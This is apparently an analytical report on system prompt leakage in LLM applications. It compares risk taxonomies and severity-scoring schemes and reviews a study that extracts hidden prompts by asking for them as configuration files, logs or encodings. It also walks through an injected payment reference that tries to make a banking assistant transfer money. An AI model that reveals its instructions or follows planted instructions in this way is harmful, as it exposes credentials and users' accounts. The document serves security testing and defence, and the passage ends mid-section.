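| Instruction | Risk (LLM08:2026) | Weakness (CWE) | Attacker's action (ATLAS) | Authoring error (prompt defects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the bank's customer assistant | Informational | None | Extraction, of little use | None |
| Use the account service for balances and transfers | Reveals functionality | CWE-1427 if outside text can trigger a transfer | Discovery of a transfer tool | Underspecified: no rule on when to ask for confirmation |
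| The account service's password | Reveals a credential, possibly critical | CWE-200 fits better than CWE-1427 | Extraction of a credential | Maintainability at most |
| Transfer limit of £2,000 per day | Reveals an internal rule | CWE-1427 if user text can override it | Discovery of a rule to evade | Missing context: no total for the day |
| Refuse questions about another person's account | Reveals a filtering rule | CWE-1427 if user text can override it | Discovery of a guardrail to evade | Underspecified: no exceptions |

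They differ most on the password. Under OWASP's list, it could count as Hidden Context Exposure or as Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is ranked second. MITRE advises that an entry other than CWE-1427 may fit when the main concern is sensitive information that a developer inserted by accident, though its example of CWE-1427 is a token in a system prompt. The alternative in the table, CWE-200, covers any product that exposes sensitive information to someone without authorisation, and SecureFlag also links it to hidden context. For Tian and colleagues, the password is barely a defect, because the assistant can use it as the developer planned. Their closest category is maintainability, since changing the password would mean editing the prompt.

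OWASP's entry treats the transfer limit and the refusal rule as information that could help an attacker, and does not cover whether the rules are correct. The prompt defect taxonomy, by contrast, identifies the missing daily total and the lack of an exception for a customer with power of attorney. Moving the limit into the account service would solve the first problem regardless of the prompt's wording. The bank would have to decide who may ask about someone else's account before software could solve the second.

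LLM08:2026, CWE-1427 and the ATLAS extraction technique do not cover an intruder rewriting the stored prompt. OWASP's entry and the ATLAS technique concern reading the hidden text, and the CWE entry concerns outside input that competes with it. A tester who used only these three might never check whether the prompt in use is the one the bank approved.

### Whether disclosure is a vulnerability

OWASP's position implies that a leaked prompt does little harm if the developer has designed the system well. Anthropic publishes its core prompts, which fits this view, although it leaves out the tool descriptions.

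Others put more weight on the attacker's preparation. MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* says that knowing how a developer has instructed a model can help an adversary understand its capabilities and write malicious prompts. Meiri (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tool schemas and guardrails before an attack, and that detecting this probing early is therefore critical. OWASP's 2025 entry includes a similar case, in which an attacker extracts a prompt that prohibits code execution and then uses prompt injection to get round the prohibition.

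Some security organisations already record system prompt disclosure as a vulnerability. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists CVE-2026-126767, an entry in the public catalogue of product vulnerabilities. Logged-in users of OpsTree REMS could make its chat assistant reveal the hidden system prompt. The summary mentions internal orchestration instructions but no password, and describes the harm as helping attackers craft further prompt injections. The American cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a proof of concept existed, that the attack could not be automated and that its technical impact was partial. The record is labelled CWE-1427.

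The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the first depends on how complete the design is. Suppose Harrow Vale moves the password out of the prompt and has the account service enforce the limit. A customer who extracts the prompt still cannot send £9,000. However, a stranger could plant an instruction in a payment reference to try to make the assistant send £1,500 from the account of the customer who reads it. That transfer is below the limit and uses the customer's privileges. The instruction is easier to write if the stranger knows the transfer tool's name and the details it requires. The leak would help little if the assistant also lost access to the tool while reading the reference, as David C recommends.

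OWASP is right about where to make repairs, because hiding the prompt would leave open the path from the payment reference to the transfer tool. But calling the leak "harmless" is too strong when some prompt injection may still succeed. A fair report would describe the leak by what it revealed, and list the password or the unprotected tool as a separate vulnerability with its own repair. Testers could also measure how much a leak helps by giving the prompt to one group of attackers but not another and comparing their success rates. Designing the prompt well does not prevent the commercial loss that concerns MITRE, because a competitor can still copy it.

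### From a list of risks to a test

A ranked list gives testers topics to examine but does not specify how to attack, how often, or what counts as success. OWASP publishes separate testing guides for that purpose. Even with a guide, testers have to make several decisions about the application they are testing.

Respan recommends that testers start by linking each category to a feature that makes it possible. For Hidden Context Exposure at Harrow Vale, that means listing everything the application puts into the model's input, including tool schemas and retrieved help pages. The testers also need to decide what access the attacker has. An anonymous visitor, a logged-in customer and a stranger who sends a payment can each reach different parts of the system. Someone who can read the bank's configuration files may not need to use the chat.

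Next, the testers need to define what counts as a leak. If they count only an exact copy of the password, they will miss a reply that spells it backwards or splits it in two. An accurate paraphrase of the refusal rule may be as useful to an attacker as the original sentence, so searching for exact text would understate the leak.

The number of attempts matters too. MITRE advises testers to repeat each test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and to test again whenever the model changes. If one attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

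1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack works 2% of the time, ten attempts have only an 18% chance of revealing it. Testers would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance, so "several" may be far too few when a single leaked password would be serious.

Some checks do not involve the model. A reviewer can search the hidden context for credentials, as SecureFlag recommends. A tester can find out whether a weakness is exploitable by trying the password from outside the bank's network and sending a request for £2,001 directly to the account service. Five requests for £2,000 on the same day would show whether the service keeps a daily total. The bank also needs test conversations with honest customers to check the refusal rule.

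The report should name the edition of the list as well as the versions of the model and prompt. "LLM07" meant System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and means Misinformation in 2026, so a developer who reads an old label without a year could work on the wrong problem. Respan also advises testers to mark untested categories as untested. A chat-only assessment of Harrow Vale could find no leak even if half the staff could read the configuration file on a server. The bank would also need to score the severity of the findings to decide which to fix first, because a position in the Top 10 does not measure it.

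## How Mend.io's AI Weakness Enumeration and other schemes score severity

A severity score is a number that ranks how urgently a developer should fix a weakness or vulnerability. In March 2026, Mend.io launched System Prompt Hardening, a product that scores flaws in system prompts from 1 to 100 using a proprietary scheme, AI Weakness Enumeration (AIWE). According to SiliconANGLE's *Mend.io launches AI system prompt hardening solution to secure LLM instructions* (2026), the company said the product would help security teams move beyond ad hoc testing and manual red teaming. Outsiders cannot reproduce an AIWE score from what Mend.io has published, but they can calculate scores by hand under several public schemes, including the one Mend.io modelled AIWE on.

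### What the scanner looks for

Mend.io's scanner searches a company's source code for system prompts. It labels some of them "conversational", because Mend.io considers open-ended chat interfaces riskier. For each prompt, it lists weaknesses with a severity level and suggests a rewrite, which a developer can compare with the original and copy into the application. Mend.io also sells automated red teaming and, according to its product page, *System prompt hardening*, uses the results to suggest further rewrites.

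The company's documentation, *System Prompt Risk*, names eight types of weakness and links each to OWASP's risk categories.

| Identifier | Weakness | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| AIWE-SP-001 | No tags separate the user's text from the developer's | Prompt injection |
| AIWE-SP-002 | No unique marker highlights the user's text | Prompt injection, prompt leakage |
| AIWE-SP-003 | No random tags, new in each session, surround the trusted instructions | Prompt injection, prompt leakage |
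| AIWE-SP-005 | No rule on harmful content from users | Prompt injection |
| AIWE-SP-006 | No rule on attempts to change the model's persona | Prompt injection, prompt leakage |
| AIWE-SP-007 | No rule on new instructions from users | Prompt injection |
| AIWE-SP-008 | No rule on generic prompt attacks | Prompt injection, improper output handling, prompt leakage |
| AIWE-SP-018 | The prompt contains secrets | Sensitive information disclosure |

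The gaps in the numbering suggest that Mend.io has drafted other types. The documentation uses the categories of OWASP's 2025 list.

Seven of the eight types flag something that the prompt lacks, and a missing sentence is weak evidence of a vulnerability. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy may resist new instructions from users even if the prompt has no rule about them. Application code can add missing tags when it assembles the model's input, and Mend.io says its scanner only partly supports prompts that code builds from several pieces. The scanner also works only on English prompts and often misses single-line ones, and customers have to switch it on.

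Harrow Vale's prompt would trigger AIWE-SP-018 for the password, and probably several of the missing-rule types. None of the eight types covers the transfer limit, although OWASP considers it a basic design error to rely on a prompt to enforce such limits.

LatticeFlow, which sells a platform for evaluating AI systems, has publicly described a simpler check that also reads prompts without attacking them. In its *System Prompt Safety Instructions*, an LLM judge gives each prompt a 1 or 0 for whether it defines the model's role, whether it defines what the model will answer and must decline, and whether it tells the model to resist attempts to override its instructions. LatticeFlow then averages each criterion over a collection of prompts, so a role score of 0.8 means 80% of them define a role. "You are a helpful assistant" scores 0 on all three criteria because it gives the model no specific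 purpose.

Harrow Vale's prompt would score 1 for role and 0 for resisting overrides. Judges could disagree about scope, because the prompt lists two tasks and one refusal but doesn't specify whether the assistant may discuss mortgages. The bank could earn full marks by adding two sentences and still leave the password in the prompt, because none of the criteria covers secrets. Anyone can see this gap from LatticeFlow's page, but the page presents no attack results, so the scores establish only that prompts contain certain kinds of text.

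### The claim to offer the "first formal methods"

In *Mend.io Launches System Prompt Hardening*, Rami Sass, general manager of Mend AI, called the product and AIWE the "first formal methods to assess and enhance" system prompts. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a formal method. Tian and colleagues classified prompt defects in 2025 but did not score them, and the scoring formula Mend.io uses dates from 2014. Mend.io may have been the first to combine defect classification with that formula in a commercial scanner. The press release also cites a Gartner finding that 32% of organisations had experienced an attack through an application's prompt in the past year, which supports the need for such a product but not the accuracy of its scores.

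Mend.io published part of its method in June, in the *Mend AI Solution Architecture Brief* (2026). AIWE multiplies a base score by an attack-surface score and an environmental score. Results of 80 or more are critical, 60 to 79.9 high, 40 to 59.9 medium, and below 40 low. The brief also lists the factors in each score. Its list of base factors includes Internal Control Effectiveness twice and omits Technical Impact, which is probably a misprint, because Technical Impact has the largest weight in the original model's base score.

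Neither the brief nor the documentation gives the values Mend.io assigns to those factors for each weakness, explains how the scanner chooses them, or includes a validation study. A customer therefore can't tell whether every embedded secret gets the same score or whether the score depends on what the secret unlocks. This matters because customers can set a threshold above which Mend.io's software automatically flags or blocks a component.

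### How the Common Weakness Scoring System works

The public model for AIWE is MITRE's *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014). MITRE now marks version 1.0 as obsolete, but apart from the apparent misprint, Mend.io's factors match it closely. An assessor chooses a value for each of 16 factors, and each value has a weight between 0 and 1. The weights produce three subscores:

Score = Base × Attack surface × Environment.

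The base subscore runs from 0 to 100, and the other two run from 0 to 1. If a weakness has a base of 80, an attack surface of 0.9 and an environment of 0.5, its score is

80 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36.

On Mend.io's scale, the base alone would be critical, but the final score is low.

The base measures how serious the weakness is in itself:

Base = 4 × IC × [10 × TI + 5 × (AP + AL) + 5 × FC].

TI is the technical impact of a successful attack. AP is the privilege the attacker gains, and AL is the layer where that privilege applies, such as the application or the network. FC is the assessor's confidence that the weakness is real and reachable. IC rates the protections inside the software, with 1 for none and 0 for complete protection. MITRE sets the whole base to 0 if TI is 0.

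The attack-surface subscore depends on what an attacker needs in order to reach the weakness:

Attack surface = [20 × (RP + RL + AV) + 20 × SC + 15 × IN + 5 × AS] ÷ 100.

RP is the privilege an attacker must already have, and RL is the layer at which they hold it. AV is the route of attack, such as the internet or physical access. SC is the proportion of installations with the weakness, IN is how much a victim has to do, and AS is the strength of the login. Values that make an attack harder receive lower weights.

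The environmental subscore places the weakness in a particular organisation:

Environment = EC × [10 × BI + 3 × DI + 4 × EX + 3 × P] ÷ 20.

BI is the impact on the business, and a value of 0 makes the whole subscore 0. DI and EX are the likelihoods that an attacker will discover the weakness and then exploit it. P is how common the weakness is, and EC represents protections outside the software.

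An assessor who does not know a factor's value gives it a weight of 0.5. Multiplying these weights pulls the score far below the midpoint. If all 16 factors are unknown, the score is 25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 3 out of 100. MITRE acknowledges that scores skew low and suggests that a tool calculate the first score before an analyst adds missing details. A code scanner has little information about the business impact or the protections outside the repository, so how it treats unknown factors could decide whether a finding is rated low or critical. Mend.io has not published how it treats them.

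### Scoring by measured attack success

Promptfoo makes software for red teaming language-model applications and bases its scores partly on the results of actual attacks. Its *Risk Scoring* gives a vulnerability up to 10 points by adding four parts. Let r be the attack success rate, as a proportion.

- Impact adds 1 to 4 points, depending on the type of vulnerability.
- Exploitability adds nothing if every attack fails, and otherwise 1.5 + 2.5r.
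- The human factor adds up to 1.5 points if a person could carry out the attack without special tools. The starting value depends on the skill required, and Promptfoo multiplies it by 0.8 + 0.2r.
- Attacks that a person can carry out easily add another 0.1 + 0.4r.

Promptfoo classes scores of 9 or more as critical, 7 to 8.9 as high, 4 to 6.9 as medium and 0.1 to 3.9 as low. In one of its examples, a basic attack makes a model produce self-harm content in two of ten attempts. Self-harm content has the maximum impact rating, so the score is 4 + 2 + 1.26 + 0.18 = 7.44, which is high. Promptfoo also labels another example high, although its score of 5.65 falls in the medium band.

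Promptfoo also scores whole systems. It starts with the score of the worst vulnerability, then adds 0.5 points for each additional critical vulnerability and 0.25 for each additional high-severity one. Customers can use the total to block a release. Minor findings don't dilute a serious one, as they would in an average.

### Scoring a route through the system

The most widely used severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities in particular products from 0 to 10. Earlier researchers found that CVSS version 3.1 gives different attacks on language models very similar scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) responded in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* by scoring an attacker's whole route instead of each attack alone.

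They applied the method to a healthcare assistant. They drew a tree with the attacker's goal at the top, such as leaking patient records, the steps towards it underneath, and defences attached to the steps that they obstruct. Each step receives the CVSS exploitability score

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

where the terms stand for the attacker's route (attack vector), the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and any action it needs from a user. If several alternative steps would serve, the method takes the highest score, because the attacker can choose the easiest. If the attacker needs every step, it takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.

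The harm enters the calculation only at the goal:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A measure harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's small example, an attacker can reach the prompt by either of two routes, which score 2.8 and 1.6, and must then carry out an injection, which scores 2.1. The easier route gives 2.8, and the injection limits the whole path to 2.1. Adding an impact of 3.6 gives 5.7.

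This approach can identify a step that many attacks share, where one defence would obstruct them all. However, where the public catalogue has no matching vulnerability, Nagaraja and Bahsi base their scores on values borrowed from one that seems similar.

One of their rules can also understate risk. It gives the final step the complexity rating shared by most of the alternative routes to it, and counts ties as high. An attacker would use the easy route, however many hard ones exist. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the tie rule as conservative, but higher complexity lowers the score, so for a defender it is the less cautious choice.

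### Scoring agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds to a CVSS score when the vulnerable system is an agent, meaning it can plan and act through tools. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

An assessor starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score, B, and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

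- Acting without human approval.
- Access to tools.
- Control through natural language.
- Use of context in making decisions.
- Variation between responses to the same input.
- Difficulty of tracing its decisions.
- Memory.
- Ability to change identity.
- Interaction with other agents.
- Ability to modify itself.

If F is the total, then

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M.

T reflects how far attackers have developed an exploit. It is 1 for active attacks, 0.97 for a working demonstration and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. The severity bands match Promptfoo's.

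In one OWASP example, the formula raises a flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1 because of the agent around it. OWASP advises the developer in such a case to restrict the agent's autonomy or tools, since fixing the original flaw would hardly reduce the risk.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so they put findings in order but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Assessors should not average scores or use decimals to rank findings within a band. OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses a band boundary, but not a difference of the same size within a band. It also calls the 0.67 minimum for mitigation provisional until organisations report how well mitigations work in practice.

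### Harrow Vale's password under four schemes

In this example, the attacker is a logged-in Harrow Vale customer, and testers obtained the password with simple requests in two of ten attempts. The account service accepts the password from anywhere on the internet. Anyone who has it can read balances and move money for every customer, with no other control to stop them.

The CWSS calculation assumes a high technical impact (0.9) and that the attacker gains partial privileges (0.9) at the application layer (1). Testers have proved the finding (1), and the software has no internal protection (1), which gives a base subscore of 94. The attacker needs an ordinary customer's privileges (0.7) in the application (1), reaches it over the internet (1) and logs in with a one-time code (0.8). No victim has to act (1), and every installation has the flaw (1), so the attack surface subscore is 0.93. The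 business impact is high (0.9), discovery is likely (1), and the likelihood of exploitation is medium (0.6) because success may take several attempts. There is no outside protection (1), and prevalence does not apply to a single finding (1), so the environmental subscore is 0.87. The final score is 94 × 0.93 × 0.87 = 76.1.

If the leak counts as data exfiltration, which has the maximum impact of 4, and anyone could carry out the attack, Promptfoo scores it 7.4, the same as the self-harm example.

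In the attack tree, the attacker must extract the password and then use it. Both steps work over the network, have low complexity and need no action from a victim. Extraction requires a customer's privileges, and the password then provides the access needed for the second step. With the standard CVSS weights, extraction scores 2.8 and use scores 3.9, and the path takes the lower score. High harm to confidentiality and integrity, with none to availability, adds 5.2. The unrounded total is just over 8.0, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1.

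This AIVSS calculation starts from an assumed CVSS score of 8.0, the figure OWASP uses to illustrate an SQL injection flaw. The assistant scores 1 each for autonomy, natural language and variation. It scores 0.5 each for its limited tools, its use of account details, its incomplete logs and its memory within a session, and 0 for the other three factors. F is therefore 5. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the score is 8 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.97, which rounds to 9.0.

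The second column below shows the scores if the account service accepted the password only from the bank's own servers, with no other facts changed. The third uses the original facts but changes one judgement.

| Scheme | Password works anywhere | Password works only from the bank's servers | One judgement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWSS, with Mend.io's bands | 76.1, high | 22.8, low | 83.0, critical, if exploitation is highly likely |
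| Promptfoo | 7.4, high | 7.4, high | 6.4, medium, if the type has high rather than critical impact |
| Attack tree | 8.1, high | 6.0, medium | 6.8, medium, if extraction is highly complex |
| AIVSS | 9.0, critical | 6.0, medium | 8.9, high, if the assistant's responses vary less |

The restriction to the bank's servers has very different effects in the four schemes. In CWSS, it counts as an outside protection, which multiplies the whole score by 0.3. In the attack tree, using the password now requires privileged access to a bank server, which makes that step harder but leaves the harm unchanged. AIVSS treats the restriction as strong mitigation, which can remove at most a third of the score. Promptfoo's score stays the same because its testers measured how often the password came out, which the restriction doesn't affect. Promptfoo lets corporate customers change a type's severity, though,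 so the bank could make the correction itself.

AIVSS gives the highest score partly because the assistant is an agent. That makes sense for an attack that works through the assistant, but someone with the password can access the account service directly. OWASP intends the calculation to apply to a specific vulnerability, but its scoring guide is mostly about what the agent can do, so two careful assessors could reach different totals for F.

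In every row, changing one reasonable judgement moves the score into another band. Promptfoo's page supports both choices in the table, because it lists data exfiltration as critical but rates an example of it as high. A scanner without information about the deployment could be much further off. If it finds the password in the prompt but marks the attacker's access, the business impact, the outside protections and the other likelihoods as unknown, and has less confidence in the finding, the CWSS score would be about 18.

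### Random outputs, new models and new tools

A measured success rate is an estimate. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56% (95% confidence interval). For Harrow Vale's password, Promptfoo's formula simplifies to 6.8 + 3.2r whenever at least one attack succeeds, where r is the success rate. The score could therefore be anything from 6.9 (medium) to 8.6 (near the top of the high band).

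The score also jumps when the success rate rises above zero. If every attempt failed, the tester would record no exploitability points and, if the other parts still applied, a score of 5.3. One success in 1,000 attempts would raise it to 6.8. Some jump is reasonable for a password, because one leak is enough to expose it. But if the true success rate is 20%, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time, so testers need to report the number of attempts with the score. Otherwise, a bank that tests less will tend to look safer.

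A score based on the prompt's text avoids this sampling problem, although an LLM judge may score a borderline case differently each time. But the score also stays the same when the bank changes the model. If a new model cut Harrow Vale's success rate from 27.0% to 8.5%, the improvement OpenAI estimated between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a text-based score would not change, and the bank's Promptfoo score would fall only from 7.7 to 7.1 because most of the points do not depend on the rate.

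Connecting a new tool can also make a weakness more severe without changing the system prompt. Suppose that Harrow Vale's assistant can only answer questions, and a stranger can override it with text in a payment reference. The attack has little technical or business impact, and the stranger gains no privileges. The attack's CWSS score is about 30, given an attack-surface subscore of 0.985 and the same likelihoods as before. The bank then connects the transfer tool, so the stranger can act with a customer's privileges and cause high impact. The score rises to about 77. If the tool's description sits outside the system prompt, as many of Claude Code's do, the prompt may not have changed. A scan of the prompt would then give the same result as before, and so might a test that counted only successful overrides.

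MITRE recommends recording every factor's weight with a CWSS score and considers adding version numbers, because scores from different versions may not be comparable. For a language-model application, the record would also need the model version, the prompt, the connected tools and the number of attempts. A change to any of these is a reason to recalculate the score.

### What would validate a score

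One kind of evidence is agreement between raters. Researchers could give several assessors the same prompts, with the same descriptions of the applications, and ask them to choose a severity band independently. Simple percentages would flatter the scheme. If two assessors each called 80% of findings high and the rest medium, they would agree on 68% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

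κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two assessors agreed on 80% of findings, κ would be only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The Harrow Vale results suggest that agreement could be low unless the scheme gives detailed guidance on borderline judgements. A scanner may give the same finding the same score every time, so it is more useful to compare its scores with those of human experts who know how the application works.

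Scores should also predict successful attacks. To test this, researchers could score a set of applications, then have testers who had not seen the scores attack each one with the same time and access. Attacks should succeed more often against the higher-scoring applications. For a scheme such as Promptfoo's, the testers would need to use new attacks, because its score already includes the results of the old ones. The scheme should also predict attacks better than a simple check, such as whether the prompt contains a secret. If it doesn't, scoring the 16 factors in CWSS or the ten in AIVSS is extra work that provides no more information.

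Even a strong correlation could mislead, because a company that writes careful prompts may also choose a more resistant model. Researchers could separate the effects of the prompt and the model by adding or removing one weakness in a prompt and repeating the attacks on the same model. This test would be particularly useful for AIWE because Mend.io's rewrites are meant to repair the weaknesses its scanner finds. A rewritten prompt may therefore score better even if it resists attacks no better.

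Attack success can validate only the likelihood part of a severity score. Whether a leaked password should rank above a change of persona depends on the harm each causes. Researchers could study that harm through incident records or by letting testers continue after the first success. For example, testers could try the password in a copy of Harrow Vale's account service and record which accounts it opened.

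## A fixed test of whether system prompts stay secret

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), of the test-equipment company Keysight, built an automated test with a fixed set of attacks and a fixed rule for what counts as success. It checks whether a model that refuses to disclose its system prompt will reveal the same content when a user asks for it in another format. They ran the test on seven models. They then tested new versions of the system prompts, rewritten by a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

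### The procedure

The tester first checks which output formats the model can produce. A model that can't write a particular encoding will return gibberish when asked for its system prompt in that encoding, and the tester could mistake this for resistance. The tester then asks for the system prompt directly, confirms that the model refuses, and requests the same content as a formatting or encoding task. Finally, an LLM judge decides whether the response leaked anything.

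Sahu and colleagues started with 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that passed the refusal check. One of their examples contains a secret key and an order never to reveal, repeat or refer to it. For one technique on one model, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = L ÷ N,

where N is the number of prompts tested and L is the number that leaked. If 44 of the 46 prompts leak, the rate is 95.7%.

The 13 techniques in the published results belong to four families. Character-level obfuscation disguises the text letter by letter, and symbolic encodings replace letters with other signs. Structured formats arrange the text as a configuration or data file. The fourth family presents the text as log entries, message headers or comments in system files. A family's success rate is often higher than that of any single technique in it, so a prompt evidently counts as leaked if at least one technique in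 the family worked.

Structured formats had success rates above 70%. The table gives the results for four of the models, before and after rewriting.

| Family | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formats | 97.8% → 67.4% | 95.7% → 43.5% | 73.9% → 10.9% | 95.7% → 76.1% |
| Logs and system files | 91.3% → 32.6% | 82.6% → 37.0% | 73.9% → 13.0% | 97.8% → 80.4% |
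| Character-level obfuscation | 41.3% → 6.5% | 65.2% → 28.3% | 30.4% → 2.2% | 78.3% → 78.3% |
| Symbolic encodings | 10.9% → 2.2% | 26.1% → 4.3% | 8.7% → 0% | 30.4% → 19.6% |

Success rates also varied between techniques in the same family. On GPT-4.1-mini, two structured formats extracted 91.3% and 95.7% of the original prompts, but a third extracted only 23.9%. The average across all 13 techniques was 39%, which understates the risk from an attacker who knows which format works best. A tester who tried only the third format would have concluded that the model was much safer.

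### Why the refusal check matters

All 46 prompts had passed the direct test, so the leaks show that a model can refuse one request for its prompt and still comply with an equivalent one. Without that refusal check, a high success rate might mean only that the prompts had no working protection. An attacker who gets the prompt as a configuration file learns just as much, since anyone can turn the file back into ordinary sentences. If Harrow Vale told its assistant to keep the prompt secret and then tested it only by asking for the prompt, the bank could pass an assistant that would give away the password if asked another way.

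Sahu and colleagues suggest that models treat the second request as a legitimate formatting task and do not apply the ban on disclosure to it. The attacker doesn't tell the model to ignore the developer, so a filter for such commands may miss the attack. This explanation fits the high rates for familiar file formats. The low rates for symbolic encodings are harder to interpret. A model that can encode a short phrase may still garble a long prompt, so some of those failures may be mistakes rather than refusals.

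A prompt can also pass the refusal check by luck. If a model disclosed its prompt in response to 20% of direct requests, it would pass a single check four times out of five. Testers should repeat the direct request as often as they try the reformatted ones and compare the disclosure rates. But luck cannot explain most of the differences in these results. On GPT-4.1-mini, one technique extracted 8.7% of the 46 prompts, and another extracted 95.7% of the same set.

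Dropping the other 34 prompts made sense for isolating the effect of the format, but a company testing its own prompts would need to report them, because a prompt that leaks on a direct request needs repair most urgently. The 46 remaining prompts are also not a random sample of prompts in use, so the success rates on them can't be used to estimate how many real prompts would leak.

### Rewriting the prompts in one pass

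The reasoning model turned loosely worded secrecy instructions into explicit rules. These prohibited revealing protected content in full, in part or in any form from which someone could reconstruct it. They also required refusing requests to transform or encode the content, and giving secrecy priority over any formatting instruction from a user. Harrow Vale's rewritten prompt would still contain the password, along with these rules. The model rewrote each prompt once, before the attacks, whereas some later methods use attack results to revise a prompt repeatedly.

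Rewriting cut the rate for structured formats on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.9% to 10.9%. On GPT-4.1-mini, 31 of the 46 prompts still leaked in at least one structured format. Llama 3 8B improved least, and three character-level techniques each succeeded on one or two more prompts than before. One log format also worked more often on GPT-4.1-mini after rewriting. The paper gives the format's new rate as 21.17%, which is impossible with 46 prompts and may be a misprint for 21.74% (ten prompts).

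Such small increases could be due to chance. The most encouraging results are uncertain too, because no leaks in 46 prompts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 8% (95% confidence interval).

Sahu and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer wording rather than rules for particular encodings, and their example names no encoding. But the instruction to refuse transformations covers every attack in the test, so the rewritten prompts had an advantage they might lose against other attacks. A better test of general resistance would include extraction methods unrelated to formatting.

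The procedure also measures a rewrite only by the change in leakage, so it would not detect whether a stricter prompt made Harrow Vale's assistant refuse a customer who wants her transfer limits in a table. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested seven defences for their effect on usefulness as well as secrecy. Adding defensive text to the prompt generally kept the application useful but gave limited protection. Filtering the output, or replacing the prompt's words with learned numerical vectors, protected the prompt better but made the application less useful.

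Yang and colleagues also suggest why written rules fail. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In successful attacks, attention shifted from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's request early in the response. Clearer wording may therefore fix a misunderstanding about what is secret without ensuring that the rule keeps influencing the response.

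### Models and judge

The results for the four models in the table are weak evidence about the best current systems. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and the other two are cheaper models from 2025. Newer models have had more training in the instruction hierarchy, but a large, recent model may still reveal its system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that an automated agent extracted system prompts from all 41 models it tried, including large commercial ones.

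More seriously, the same model rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks. If it did not classify a partial clue to the password as a leak, it might neither forbid such clues in the new prompt nor flag them in the responses. The rewritten prompt would then appear safer than it was. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no measure does not distinguish a leaked fragment from a complete prompt, and that some borderline responses may need human judgement.

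Other studies disagree about how far testers can trust LLM judges. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) calls them a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results when judges had to decide whether attacks had produced harmful content. Human raters labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped two percentages. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

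Those responses were unusually difficult to judge, because the researchers left out everything that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals. Harmfulness is also a vaguer criterion than whether a response contains text from a known prompt. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, human raters and LLM judges agreed much more on whether an attack had succeeded (kappa 0.905) than on whether the agent had done its job usefully (0.540). The human raters' agreement with one another showed the same pattern (0.775 and 0.505).

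Leak detection should be closer to the first task, except that the attacks in the Keysight test are designed to change how the text looks. That could be a problem, since *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for testing judges, found that paraphrases and small formatting changes could change their verdicts.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

A judge can miss real leaks or flag clean responses. If t is the true leak rate, R the share of real leaks that the judge catches and F the share of clean responses that it wrongly flags, then

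reported rate = t × R + (1 − t) × F.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested a judge on a related task, finding memories that an assistant had carried into an unrelated subject. The judge caught 85% of the problems a human annotator had identified, and 68% of its flags were correct. The sample had 52 responses, so these percentages imply that the judge caught 17 of 20 real problems and wrongly flagged 8 of 32 clean responses. R is therefore 0.85 and F is 0.25.

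Suppose a judge with the same error rates assessed a rewrite that cut leaks from 95% to 5%. The judge would report a fall from 82% to 28%. The rewrite would appear to leave a substantial problem, although most of the remaining "leaks" would be false alarms.

The Keysight judge cannot have wrongly flagged a quarter of clean responses in every condition. At that rate, it would have flagged about 11 of Gemini's 46 prompts for each symbolic encoding technique, but it flagged none after the prompts were rewritten. The judge may still have missed leaks, though, and it would be most likely to miss them in an unusual encoding.

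False alarms matter more when a tester makes repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean responses and a tester tries 13 techniques, a prompt that never leaks has about a 23% chance of at least one flag. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generated many variations of a request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This correction doesn't count successful attacks that the judge missed. Adding judges may not help, because the researchers found cases where several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

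### Using the test on a real application

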